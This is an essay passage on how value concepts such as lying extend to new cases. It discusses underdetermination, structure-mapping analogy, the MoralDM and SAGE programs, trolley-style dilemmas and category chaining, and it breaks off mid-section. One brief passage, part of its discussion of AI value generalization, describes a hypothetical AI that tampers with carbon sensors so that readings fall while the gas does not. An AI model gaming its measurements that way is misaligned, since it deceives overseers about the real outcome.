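# Extending value concepts to unfamiliar cases by analogy, and where the extension fails

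## What is a value concept, and in what ways can a case be new to it?

A concept is a way of sorting cases into those it applies to and those it doesn't, and the set of cases it applies to is its extension. The extension of "triangle" includes every triangle, even those nobody has drawn. A value concept, such as harm, death or fairness, is one where applying it to a case changes what ought to be done. For example, once a doctor finds that a patient is dead, resuscitation stops and the organs may go to someone else. People and machines learn value concepts from a limited range of cases and then have to extend them, which means applying them to cases outside that range.

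Philosophers have long studied a closely related kind of concept, the "thick" concept, which both evaluates and describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous". Calling Jane courageous praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, since they evaluate with little description. Many value concepts are thick, but some, such as "death", are not. Calling someone dead is neither praise nor blame, though whether the word applies matters a great deal. The descriptive part matters most for extension, because it gives a learner something to look for in a case nobody has judged yet.

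In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. (The first figure is rough because the annotators agreed on that item only about 75% of the time.) A preference records that someone liked one answer better than another, but not which feature made it better, and we need to know that feature to apply the value to a new case.

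### Learning not to lie

Lying is a convenient example of a value concept because psychologists have studied it closely in children and adults. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, lists three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Most of the lies that a child hears about have all three features.

Children seem to learn that lies are false before they learn that lying depends on what the speaker knows. Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013), in *Right and righteous*, found that three- to five-year-olds readily matched false statements with the word "lie" but showed little awareness that the word assumes something about the speaker's knowledge. Rizzo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Lying, Negligence, or Lack of Knowledge?*, told 121 children aged 3 to 13 about Sam, whose brother slips two juice boxes into Sam's school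 bag while he sleeps. The next day Sam, unaware of this, tells his teacher that he has no juice. Asked whether Sam thought he was doing something OK, 37% of the youngest group said yes, compared with 46% of the six- to nine-year-olds and 79% of the oldest group. Among children who disapproved of the claim, the youngest tended to object that Sam had lied, and the oldest that he should have checked his bag. Every child had first confirmed that Sam never looked inside, so the younger children knew this but did not use it when judging him.

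According to research summarised in *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, children reliably distinguish lying from truth-telling by the age of four. A child who considered only whether a statement was false could do this too, as long as nobody in the test made an honest mistake.

Examples are one source of the concept, and rules stated by adults are another. The wording of a rule may not settle its scope. "Do not lie" could forbid only one's own lies, or it could also require minimizing lies by other people. People usually adopt the narrow reading, and they do so quickly. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred a rule against causing that outcome but not against allowing it.

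One explanation comes from research on how people learn words. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues apply the "size principle", which favours the smallest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If a rule covers *k* kinds of act and examples are drawn at random from them, the chance of seeing any particular sequence of *n* examples is (1/*k*)ⁿ. Three examples that fit both rules therefore favour a rule that covers 10 kinds of act over one that covers 20 by a factor of eight. After one example the factor is only two, which seems weak support for such a firm inference. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also expect a new rule to forbid acts because most rules they have learned do, which would help explain the inference. Adults also acquire new moral rules, as *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* points out.

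Children also hear reasons. A parent may explain that people who believe a lie act on it and get hurt, or that nobody trusts a liar. A reason covers cases that the examples and the rule leave out, such as a true statement chosen to mislead. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) makes a similar point about predicting what other people want. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine would help, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated without ever having seen her go to a clinic.

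### Why examples never fix one extension

A child might form either of two rules about what a lie is. Under rule A, a lie is a false statement. Under rule B, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive.

| Case | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, honestly made | not a lie | not a lie |
| Deliberate falsehood | lie | lie |
| Honest mistake (Sam and the juice) | lie | not a lie |
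| Meant to deceive, but true by accident | not a lie | lie |

A child whose lessons all came from the top two rows has no evidence for one rule over the other. A lesson about honest mistakes would rule out A, but it would leave a rule C, under which a lie must be false, believed false, and meant to deceive. C matches B on the first three rows and differs on the fourth. More examples can rule out some rival rules but never all of them, because for any finite set of judged cases and any rule that fits them, someone can write a second rule that gives the same verdicts on those cases and the opposite verdict on some case outside the set.

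Adults disagree about the bottom row. In *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri gave 125 people short stories. In one, Karen thinks that her children swam in a neighbour's pool and tells him that they did not. The children had swum in one version of the story but, unknown to Karen, had not in the other. Participants had to wait at least thirty seconds before answering and knew that they might have to justify their answers. When the statement was false, 94% said that the speaker lied, compared with 58% when it happened to be true. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In earlier experiments by the same pair, nearly 80% called a dishonest but true statement a lie when they could answer only yes or no, but just 10% did so in another experiment, where they chose between "tried to lie and did" and "tried to lie but didn't". Critics reply that this second pair of options confuses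 people. Turri and Turri lean towards the view that falsity is part of the prototype, or typical case, of a lie but is not strictly required, much as flight is part of the prototype of a bird although penguins are birds.

A case is hard if competent, informed users of a concept disagree about it, or if the concept's usual criteria conflict. Karen's accidentally true statement is hard in both ways.

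Philosophers have made the general point more sharply. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) retells W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "temporal stage of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and whatever the linguist observes fits all three. Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

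Goodman concluded that no account of induction can favour one continuation of a pattern over its rivals. Norton disputes this in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*. In Norton's view, it was already well known that past patterns can continue in many ways, and Goodman's stronger argument depends on a perfect symmetry between "green" and "grue" which, once granted, undoes the argument's novelty. For value concepts, the weaker, well-known point is enough. Some continuations may be far more reasonable than others, but the examples alone do not determine which.

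Examples alone don't settle how a concept extends to a new case, so every learner also relies on something else. People use the size principle, expectations from earlier rules, and reasons. Machine-learning systems tend to favour whatever distinction is simplest to learn. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn to separate white from green, which fits every training picture but fails on a wolf in a meadow. The preference for simplicity would then settle the extension, but not in the way the person who labelled the pictures intended.

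### Three degrees of novelty

How much trouble this causes depends on how a new case differs from the old ones. In the mildest form, the item is new but its features are familiar. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, since a scorpion threatens health like many other things that people avoid. A lie typed into an app that did not exist last year is new in the same way. The sender knows the statement is false and means to deceive, so it counts as a lie under rules A, B and C.

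A case is new in a deeper way when features that used to occur together no longer do. Karen's statement is true but made with a dishonest intention, and Sam's is false but made without one. The features of death separated in a similar way once surgeons could stop a heart and restart it. Franklin and colleagues call this "splintering", and they hold that every human concept outside mathematics can splinter because each rests on a collection of correlated features. They assert this sweeping claim more than they defend it, but it fits lying well. Whether features have separated also depends on the learner. An honest mistake may be new to a four-year-old, while adults settled long ago whether it counts as a lie.

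The most radical kind of novelty is a change in the picture of the world that leaves the old feature out entirely. Rane and colleagues give examples from the history of science. "Planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer", a name that made sense when the stars were thought to be fixed, and an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist could both speak of "motion" without being able to assess each other's claims about it. The same could happen to lying. Rules B and C mention what the speaker believes and intends, but if the speaker is an artificial neural network described only by a list of numerical weights, nothing on the list is labelled "belief" or "intention". Kneer's remedy is to look for a counterpart, such as a state in which the machine represents a sentence as false. That may work for lying. If the new picture contained no counterpart, an agent with a goal defined in the old terms would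 face what AI researchers call an ontological crisis.

These kinds of novelty differ from ordinary vagueness. It is vague how much a fisherman may exaggerate before he is lying, because the cases differ by degree and no sharp line divides them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann raised a different problem when he asked what to say of a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. He called the feature of language that such cases expose "open texture". Shapiro (2025) observes that these cases typically arise unexpectedly, from a thought experiment or from a familiar word in an unfamiliar setting, though he allows that on some views of vagueness, it is not easy to separate from open texture.

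Whether a case is new doesn't determine whether it is hard. People have argued over white lies for centuries, while a lie told in a new app is an easy case.

### Analogy, and three questions to keep apart

People often reason about a new case by analogy. They notice how the new case, the target, resembles a familiar one, the base, and carry something over from the base to the target. With a value concept, they can carry over the classification and what follows from it for praise, blame or action, or just one of these. For example, someone might grant that a robot lied and still think it absurd to blame a robot.

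Kneer tested whether people apply the concept of lying, and its moral consequences, to a robot. His 333 American participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks that the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot. When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken lied, whether he was human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blame did not differ reliably between the two either. So most people extended both "lie" and its moral consequences to the robot. The experiment does not establish that they did so by analogy, because each participant saw only one version of Ken, and some may have checked the familiar features of lying one by one.

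Kneer's result concerns how people extend a concept. In language models, the wording of a value is a poor guide to how training on it affects other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained language models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each round of training shifted the models' behaviour across 66 values. All the values came from the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its models should act. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45), but still far below the ceiling of about 0.89 for predictions of this kind.

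A third question is how people or machines *ought* to extend a concept, and neither set of numbers is enough to answer it. An accidentally true statement doesn't become a lie because 58% of people call it one, nor would it if a model treated it as one. These findings can still be relevant, because verdicts that shift with the wording of a question are weaker evidence of what the concept requires.

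This is a practical problem for AI, because a system that acts on learned values will meet cases that nobody has labelled. De Font-Reaulx calls it the value generalization problem. A machine's model of someone's values may be correct for everything the person has ever expressed and still be wrong about the rest. The problem grows as systems become more capable. A program that picks the next song needs to be right only about songs, but a system that can affect almost anything has to be right about nearly all of it, including unprecedented catastrophes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that machines should model the justification behind a value as well as the value itself, so that the value can guide decisions in situations its first users never considered.

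A capable system may also produce new cases itself. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI whose task is to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. During training, a lower reading always meant less gas. Once the system can tamper with the sensors, it can create a new case in which the reading falls but the amount of gas does not.

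## How does an analogy carry a moral judgment from one case to another?

Any two cases are alike in some ways and unlike in others, so an account of analogy has to explain which likenesses count. The best-known account is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which describe a single thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more things ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Some relations connect other relations, as when the sun's pull *causes* the planet to revolve. An analogy carries over relations but leaves out most attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system may well conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but does not conclude that the nucleus is yellow.

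Counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy. Gentner points out that "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Surface similarity is likeness between the objects themselves, while structural similarity is likeness in the relations among them, especially causes and reasons.

### From a wrestler to a ping-pong player

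A story that many Iranians know shows how the theory applies to a value. Pourya Vali, the most famous wrestler of his time, is about to face a young athlete. In a mosque he overhears the young man's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali decides the young man needs the money more than he does and loses on purpose. Suppose someone who knows this story hears about Ali, the best ping-pong player in his city. Ali overhears a mother praying that her son will beat him and use the prize money to get married. The wrestling story is the base, and Ali's choice is the target.

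The listener must pair the people and things in one story with those in the other. Each may have only one partner, so if Pourya Vali pairs with Ali, he cannot also pair with Ali's opponent. The pairing must also preserve the relations, a requirement known as parallel connectivity. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) states that if a relation R(x₁, x₂) in the base maps to R′(y₁, y₂) in the target, then x₁ must map to y₁ and x₂ to y₂. "Pourya Vali is stronger than the young wrestler" can match "Ali is stronger than the young player" only if the two champions are paired and the two challengers are paired.

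These rules matter for moral cases. Suppose Ali were the unknown challenger and the praying woman were the champion's mother. Ali would then correspond to Pourya Vali because he overhears the prayer, but to the young wrestler because he is the weaker player. He cannot correspond to both, so part of the analogy must be dropped.

Many relations could still carry over. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only "heavier" carries over to the atom, because it is connected to attraction and orbit while "hotter" is not. In the wrestling story, the young man's need, the prayer and the decision to lose form a chain of reasons, so a listener is more likely to carry them over than the mosque, which is an isolated detail.

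The listener transfers the moral judgment last. In the matched part of the base, the champion loses on purpose because his opponent needs the money more. The target has no counterpart to this, so the listener infers that "Ali should lose". This candidate inference is only a guess, and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists the tests it must pass: it must fit the matching, it must not contradict what the listener already knows about the target, and, if the listener has a goal, it should bear on that goal.

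None of these tests establishes whether Pourya Vali did the right thing, or whether the relations shared by the two stories are good reasons for doing it again. The theory describes how people draw moral inferences, and a person can follow every step and still reach a bad conclusion. Traditions that use analogy to settle what people *ought* to do therefore add conditions. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) describes *qiyas*, the analogical reasoning of Islamic law. The Qur'an forbids wine because it intoxicates, and jurists extend the ban to nabidh, an alcoholic drink made from dates, for the same reason. A merely physical likeness between cases is not enough, and jurists may not reason from a ruling that was itself an exception.

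### Which case comes to mind

People can reason from a familiar case only if they think of it, and structure matters much less in recalling a case than in reasoning from it. In early experiments, participants memorised some stories and later read new ones. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and settings. Participants often failed to recall stories with the same relations, which would have helped them more.

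Gentner describes a study by Trench and Minervino that addressed the objection that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike remembering things from life. The study used popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that participants had already seen. Participants had to find a persuasive analogy for a new situation that had the same structure as one of the films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Torabian, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Analogical Retrieval of Folktales*, found the same tendency in American and Iranian readers. Structurally similar stories often reminded them of folktales familiar in their own culture, and did so more often when the surface matched too.

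Surface similarity largely determines which case people recall, while structural similarity determines what they infer from it. This works fairly well in everyday life, because things that look alike often work alike. Experts also get better at recalling cases by structure alone. But a radically new case may look nothing like the familiar case that shares its moral structure, so the useful precedent may never occur to anyone.

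Children rely on surface features even when asked for the moral of a story. In an experiment by Darcia Narvaez and colleagues, which Dehghani recounts, schoolchildren and university students read moral stories and picked out others that resembled them. The younger children were less likely to choose a story with the same theme, and a story with the same actions but a different theme was a strong distractor at every age. Narvaez concluded that moral stories cannot teach children themes they fail to extract. Dehghani replies that children hear the same stories many times and can grasp the theme later, once they know enough to notice the relations.

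### Two bombs in a restaurant

A pair of cases by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich shows how one relation can stop a moral judgment from transferring. In both, a bomb in a restaurant threatens to kill nine guests. In one, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the nine. Blass and Forbus report in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015) that participants generally found it acceptable to throw the bomb but not the guest.

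The numbers are the same and the settings are nearly identical, so each case is likely to remind people of the other. Most of the facts that Blass and Forbus use to describe the two cases are also the same. (A protected value is a rule about acts, such as "it is wrong to kill a person", that people refuse to trade off against good outcomes.)

| Fact about the case | Bomb onto patio | Guest onto bomb |
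|---|---|---|
| Acting violates a protected value | yes | yes |
| Doing nothing violates a protected value | yes | yes |
| The person is directly responsible for the act | yes | yes |
| Acting prevents another bad outcome | yes | yes |
| The harm is the means of preventing that outcome | no | yes |

Suppose someone accepts the verdict in the patio case and then considers the guest case. They pair the two acts, the two victims and the two groups of nine, and the first four rows match. The verdict "go ahead" belongs to a system of reasons that also includes the last row, where the death on the patio is a side effect because the nine would survive even if the patio were empty. Carrying this system across yields the candidate inference that the thrown guest's death is also a side effect. That inference is false because the plan works only if the guest is on the bomb, so the permission does not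 transfer.

Philosophers call the underlying rule the principle of double effect, which permits harm that is a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not harm caused as a means of preventing it. Blass and Forbus adopt it as the simplest account of these results, while acknowledging that other experiments seem to contradict it. An analogy can be consistent with the principle without anyone stating it, but only if the description includes the last row. Someone who remembered the patio case only as "one died so that nine could live" would extend the permission to the guest case.

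### Putting the theory into a program

Structure-mapping is explicit enough for a computer to carry out. The Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, takes two cases written as logical statements and returns up to three ways of matching them. Each match includes a list of pairs, candidate inferences and a similarity score.

Running SME on a lifetime of remembered cases would take far too long, so Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law built MAC/FAC ("many are called, but few are chosen") to narrow the field. It first counts how often each predicate, such as "throw" or "kill", appears in a case. To compare two cases, it multiplies their counts for each predicate and adds up the products. This is quick, but the counts do not record who did what to whom, so a guest thrown onto a bomb would score the same as a bomb thrown onto a guest. At most three cases go on to the second stage, where SME compares their structure.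 In the program, as in people, surface similarity mainly affects recall, and structure mainly affects inference.

A third program, SAGE, merges similar cases into generalisations. It replaces particular people and objects with abstract ones and gives each fact a probability equal to its frequency in the merged cases. If one story in four involves a trolley, "there is a trolley" gets a probability of 1/4. When SAGE matches the generalisation to a new case, it ignores facts whose probability is below a chosen cutoff, so incidental details drop out as it merges more cases. The generalisation resembles a prototype, whereas a single stored case is an exemplar.

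MoralDM applies these tools to moral dilemmas. The original 2008 version, which Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues describe in *MoralDM*, combined hand-written moral rules with SME. It decided a road-safety case by analogy with a famine case. Moving road-safety funds from one area to another would save 200 lives but lose 50, much as sending a food convoy to a different refugee camp would save 1,000 people but let 100 die. The stories share hardly any objects, but in both the program chose to leave things as they were, as most people did. On twelve dilemmas of this sort, its analogies matched the majority of human participants eleven times and its rules eight times. However, it compared each dilemma with every solved case in memory, which no person could do.

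Blass and Forbus tested whether MoralDM could work with MAC/FAC and SAGE instead. They used eight trolley-like problems, in which someone can save several people but one other person dies as a result. The problems form four easily confused pairs, like the two bomb cases, and in each pair the act is acceptable in one problem and unacceptable in the other. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with most participants in the original study, so the experiment measured how well the program matched people's moral judgments, not whether those judgments were right.

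For each problem, Blass and Forbus trained the program on every non-empty subset of the other seven. That gave 127 trials per problem, or 1,016 across all eight, for each method. Every training case included the right choice and a justification, because parents who tell children a moral tale usually explain why the right choice was right.

Searching SAGE's generalisations worked as well as comparing the new problem with every stored case, and both methods were perfect when all seven training cases were available. Searching individual cases with MAC/FAC did worse. Blass and Forbus explain in their supplement that its accuracy rose to nearly 100% with four training cases, then fell to 75% with seven. The extra cases included more that resembled the new problem but had the opposite verdict, and these could fill MAC/FAC's shortlist. SAGE's generalisations avoided this because they no longer included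 details such as bombs and trolleys.

The improvement with more training is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that learned nothing from one case to the next, but always recognised a good match, would produce the same rising curve. Of the seven other problems, three have the same verdict as the test problem and four have the opposite one. No method could answer without at least one of the three among its training cases. The chance of having one is 43% with a single training case, 71% with two, 89% with three, 97% with four and 100% with five or more.

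The scores also don't measure how often MoralDM would be misled by a precedent that its consistency check failed to catch. The check discarded any match that implied something the program knew to be false. In these eight problems it caught every misleading precedent, so the program could only give the right answer or no answer. Its accuracy therefore measures how often its fast search found a usable precedent.

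The check worked because hand-written rules had already determined whether each harm was a means or a side effect. As Blass and Forbus observe, their system followed the principle of double effect without being given the principle, but they did give the system the one relation that decided all eight verdicts. In their notation, a relation counts as absent when the rules fail to infer it. If a new case involved using someone in a way the rules did not cover, the system would treat the harm as a side effect and could wrongly carry over a judgment that the act is permissible. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and hope that a later system will learn such relations itself.

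### Stories that people already know

In 2009, Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, looked for structure-mapping in people's own moral choices. Their participants were 364 young Iranians, mostly students, and 48 undergraduates at Northwestern University in the United States. The researchers never presented the story of Pourya Vali. They assumed that the Iranians knew it, and gave each participant one of four variants:

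- **Surface changed:** Ali plays ping-pong, and the young opponent wants the money to get married.
- **Structure changed:** the men wrestle, as in the original, but the mother wants the prize to buy herself expensive new clothes.
- **Both changed:** the men play ping-pong, and the mother wants new clothes.
- **Sacred value changed:** Ali is the young challenger, and the mother prays that her famous son will keep his title.

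Participants chose whether Ali should win, or lose and make the old woman happy. They then named any story that the dilemma brought to mind and listed the similarities and differences. The Americans read translations with familiar names and sports. If people reason by structure-mapping, Iranians should favour sacrifice when only the surface changes and favour it less when the structure changes. Americans, who don't know the story, should answer the same way for each version.

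The table shows the share of participants who chose sacrifice, together with results for two further stories that the same participants considered.

| Version | Wrestler: Iranians | Wrestler: Americans | War: Iranians | War: Americans | Train: Iranians | Train: Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changed | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Structure changed | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
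| Both changed | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Sacred value changed | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.22 | not used | not used |

For the wrestler, three of the four Iranian figures fit the theory. Sacrifice was less popular when the mother wanted clothes (0.65) than when her son wanted to marry (0.83). Making Ali the challenger had a similar effect (0.68), as expected if this change disrupts the pairing of the characters.

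The 0.82 is unexpected because that version has the same structural change that lowered the figure to 0.65, and changing the sport as well should not have raised it again. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other stories also led people to choose sacrifice. When both the sport and the motive changed, fewer Iranians thought of Pourya Vali (51%, compared with 66% when only the surface changed), and more thought of other tales that praise sacrifice, chiefly one about another wrestler and one about a running race. Among those who chose sacrifice, 31% named an alternative story, compared with 12% in the surface-only version. That difference is large enough to matter, but the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and the experiment could not show what these people would have chosen without the other stories.

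The war story produced the same awkward pattern. In it, a boy called Hossein jumps under an enemy tank with a grenade during the Iran–Iraq war and saves part of a city. The structurally changed version makes his death unnecessary, because he could instead warn his commander, who would order other units to strike. Iranian support for sacrifice fell from 0.50 to 0.32 with this change, but was 0.45 when the surface details changed too.

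Dehghani calls the pattern puzzling and reports a third story that tests his explanation better. A farmer sees a landslide blocking a railway line, sets fire to his coat and stands on the track to stop an oncoming train. Iranian children read this story in a third-grade textbook, so most know the same version and have few similar tales to confuse it with. This time, changing both surface and structure lowered the share who chose sacrifice to 47%, as the theory predicts. The story also separates recall from inference. The version that changed only the structure reminded 98% of Iranian participants of the farmer, more than any other version, yet only 56% of those who read it chose sacrifice.

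The contrast between the two groups is harder to interpret. Hardly any Americans wanted Ali to lose in any version, and Dehghani and colleagues speculate that the Americans cared more about playing by the rules. Their figures could not have fallen much further, so the lack of a difference between versions means little. With about a dozen Americans per version, the 0.07 is probably one person. In the war story, where the American figures had more room to vary, they rise and fall in much the same way as the Iranian ones, though the differences are not statistically significant. Perhaps people can see without the help of an old story that dying is less admirable when a warning would be enough.

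Another possibility is that Iranians value sacrifice more in general, and that both the stories and the answers reflect this. Dehghani responds that people's choices matched what they noticed. In the wrestler experiment, 92% of the Iranians who listed structural similarities to the old story chose sacrifice, while 71% of those who listed structural differences chose to win. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the analogy influenced the choices, but it is not decisive, because participants made their lists after choosing and may have looked for similarities that justified the choice.

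Dehghani also gave the three stories to MoralDM. When only the surface changed, the program copied the hero's sacrifice. When the structure changed, it rejected the analogy and used a rule that favoured the agent's own interests. The structural change shifted the program's answer in the same direction as people's answers, but its answer no longer matched the majority's, since most Iranian participants wanted Ali to lose in every version of the wrestling story.

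### Who decides which relations matter?

All of these programs start matching only after someone has described the cases. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argue that this leaves out the most important part of the process, which is working out what is going on in a confusing situation. A researcher who writes a tidy list of relations has already done most of that work for the program. Chalmers and colleagues add that people may see the same situation differently depending on the context and their state of mind, so no single description belongs to it. They also reject the idea that a separate "representation module" could supply the descriptions ready-made, because they hold that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle.

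The bomb cases support this worry, because researchers have described them in two ways. For Blass and Forbus, the crucial relation is whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others. The 2008 MoralDM paper, following Waldmann and Dieterich, distinguishes acting on the source of the harm (the bomb) from acting on its victim (the guest). Either description explains why people accept one act and reject the other.

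The two descriptions give different verdicts in a variant of the trolley problem by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them. The trolley will stop only because it hits one person standing on the loop. Diverting it acts on the source of the harm, like throwing the bomb, but the one person's death is the means of saving the five, like the death of the thrown guest. The permission from the patio case carries over under the first description but not the second. SME can work out what follows from either description, but it can't determine which one captures what matters morally.

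In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) reply that the idea of analogy as a kind of perception is too vague to be a technical proposal. They defend a single matching process that works across many subjects, wherever its descriptions come from. Studying that process separately is reasonable if it explains how people behave once they have a description, and the evidence on what people infer from analogies suggests that it does.

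Comparing cases can help people find a morally important relation as well as use one. Gentner notes that once people have lined up two cases, differences between things that play the same role in both tend to stand out. Someone who compares the bomb cases side by side may notice for the first time that one death is a means and the other is not. But this only works if they already represent the relation in some form. When nobody has yet recognised the feature that makes a new case wrong, lining it up with an old one may only confirm the old verdict.

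### One consideration among many

People can also recall a story with the same structure and still not accept the candidate inference, as the war story shows. When only its surface changed, 93% of the Iranians thought of Hossein, but they split about evenly over whether the boy should give up his life.

Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell's theory of moral judgment leads us to expect this. In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), they argue that people reach moral judgments by fitting together many considerations about rights, duties and consequences. ("Deontological" refers to duties.) On accounts of this kind, considerations that support each other gain strength and those that conflict weaken each other, until they all settle into a stable pattern that includes the verdict. For Ali, Pourya Vali's example and the young man's need favour losing, while the duty to compete honestly favours winning.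 An American and an Iranian could draw the same analogy and still disagree because they give different weight to honest competition.

On a coherence account, the verdict can also influence the reasons. Holyoak and Dan Simon found this in a 1999 study in which participants judged a lawsuit over a message on an internet bulletin board. One of the disputed questions was whether the bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network. As participants moved towards a verdict, their views on the disputed questions shifted to support it. If people adjust an analogy to fit their conclusion, the analogy can't be the independent source of that conclusion.

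A defender of structure-mapping can accept most of this. The theory explains where candidate inferences come from, and coherence may explain which of them people keep. Gentner's own account includes an evaluation stage, though its tests are far less demanding than a full weighing of duties and consequences. On this view, an analogy suggests a verdict, which people accept only if no weightier consideration opposes it. But then structure-mapping alone no longer predicts what people will decide.

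Under the coherence account, almost any verdict can be made to look coherent if the weights are free to vary, so the account needs an independent measure of how much each consideration matters to a person. A coherent verdict can also be wrong. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, argue that the coherence process is generally adaptive but that bias easily takes over when mistaken or overweighted considerations dominate the network. They trace confirmation bias and motivated reasoning to this dominance.

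The two theories also differ over whether the judgment of the familiar case can change. In structure-mapping, people apply the verdict on the base to the target, and their verdict on the base stays the same. If people seek coherence, a new case can lead them to revise their judgment of the old one. Someone who decides that throwing the bomb and throwing the guest are alike in every way that matters might accept both acts, or might condemn the one they used to accept.

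## How do concepts grow case by case, and when does growth change their meaning?

Each analogy extends a concept from one case to another, and once people accept the new case, it can become the familiar case for the next extension. Linguists call this process chaining. One of George Lakoff's best-known examples is the Japanese word "hon". Japanese speakers must put a classifier, a short word that sorts nouns into kinds, between a number and a noun. "Hon" is the classifier for long thin objects such as pencils, sticks and trees. Speakers also use it for martial arts contests with swords and for medical injections, because swords and needles are long and thin. A sword contest and an injection have little in common, but each is linked to more typical members of the category.

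Lakoff pictured these chains as extending from a central core. Habibi, Kemp and Xu (2020), in *Chaining and the growth of linguistic categories*, point out that chaining doesn't need a core. If a new item only has to resemble some existing member, the category can grow in any direction. This matters for values because a core could keep a meaning stable. A teacher deciding whether an incident is bullying could compare it with a typical case, or with the most similar incident the school has already called bullying, and the two comparisons may give different answers.

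### Two rules for admitting a new member

Psychologists have turned these two comparisons into formulas. Both treat items as points in a space where similar items lie close together. Under the exemplar rule, people compare a new item with every remembered member of a category *c*:

exemplar score of *c* = Σ exp(−*s* · d(x∗, x)²), added up over every member x of *c*

Here x∗ is the new item, x is an existing member, and d(x∗, x) is the distance between them. The sensitivity *s*, a positive number, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and exp(−z) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −z. A member identical to the new item therefore adds 1 to the score, and a distant member adds almost nothing.

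Under the prototype rule, people compare the new item only with the category's average member, p:

prototype score of *c* = exp(−d(x∗, p)²), where p is the sum of the members' positions divided by their number

Under either rule, the new item joins the category with the higher score. Suppose the space is a line and *s* is 1. Category A has members at 0, 1 and 8, category B has members at 4, 5 and 6, and the new item is at 7.5.

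| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the new item to the members | 7.5, 6.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 |
| Exemplar score | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Position of the average member | 3 | 5 |
| Distance from the new item to the average | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The exemplar rule puts the new item in A only because of the stray member at 8, while the prototype rule puts it in B. If admitting 8 to A was a mistake, the exemplar rule extends that mistake to the new item, but the prototype rule reduces its effect.

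The result depends on the sensitivity *s* as well. When *s* is 0.01, distant members count nearly as much as close ones, and the exemplar rule also gives B (2.80 against 2.22). A concept that grows by exemplars follows the nearest precedent only when similarity falls quickly with distance.

### Which rule fits the history of words?

Habibi and colleagues tested the rules on Chinese, which also requires classifiers. They took a large list of classifier–noun pairs, dated each pair by its first appearance in Google's collection of scanned books, and kept 8,371 pairs covering 4,045 nouns. For each new pairing between 1951 and 2003, a model had to predict the classifier from earlier pairings alone. They measured distances between nouns using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words appear. They used embeddings of the nouns' English translations because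 modern Chinese text already contains the pairings the models had to predict.

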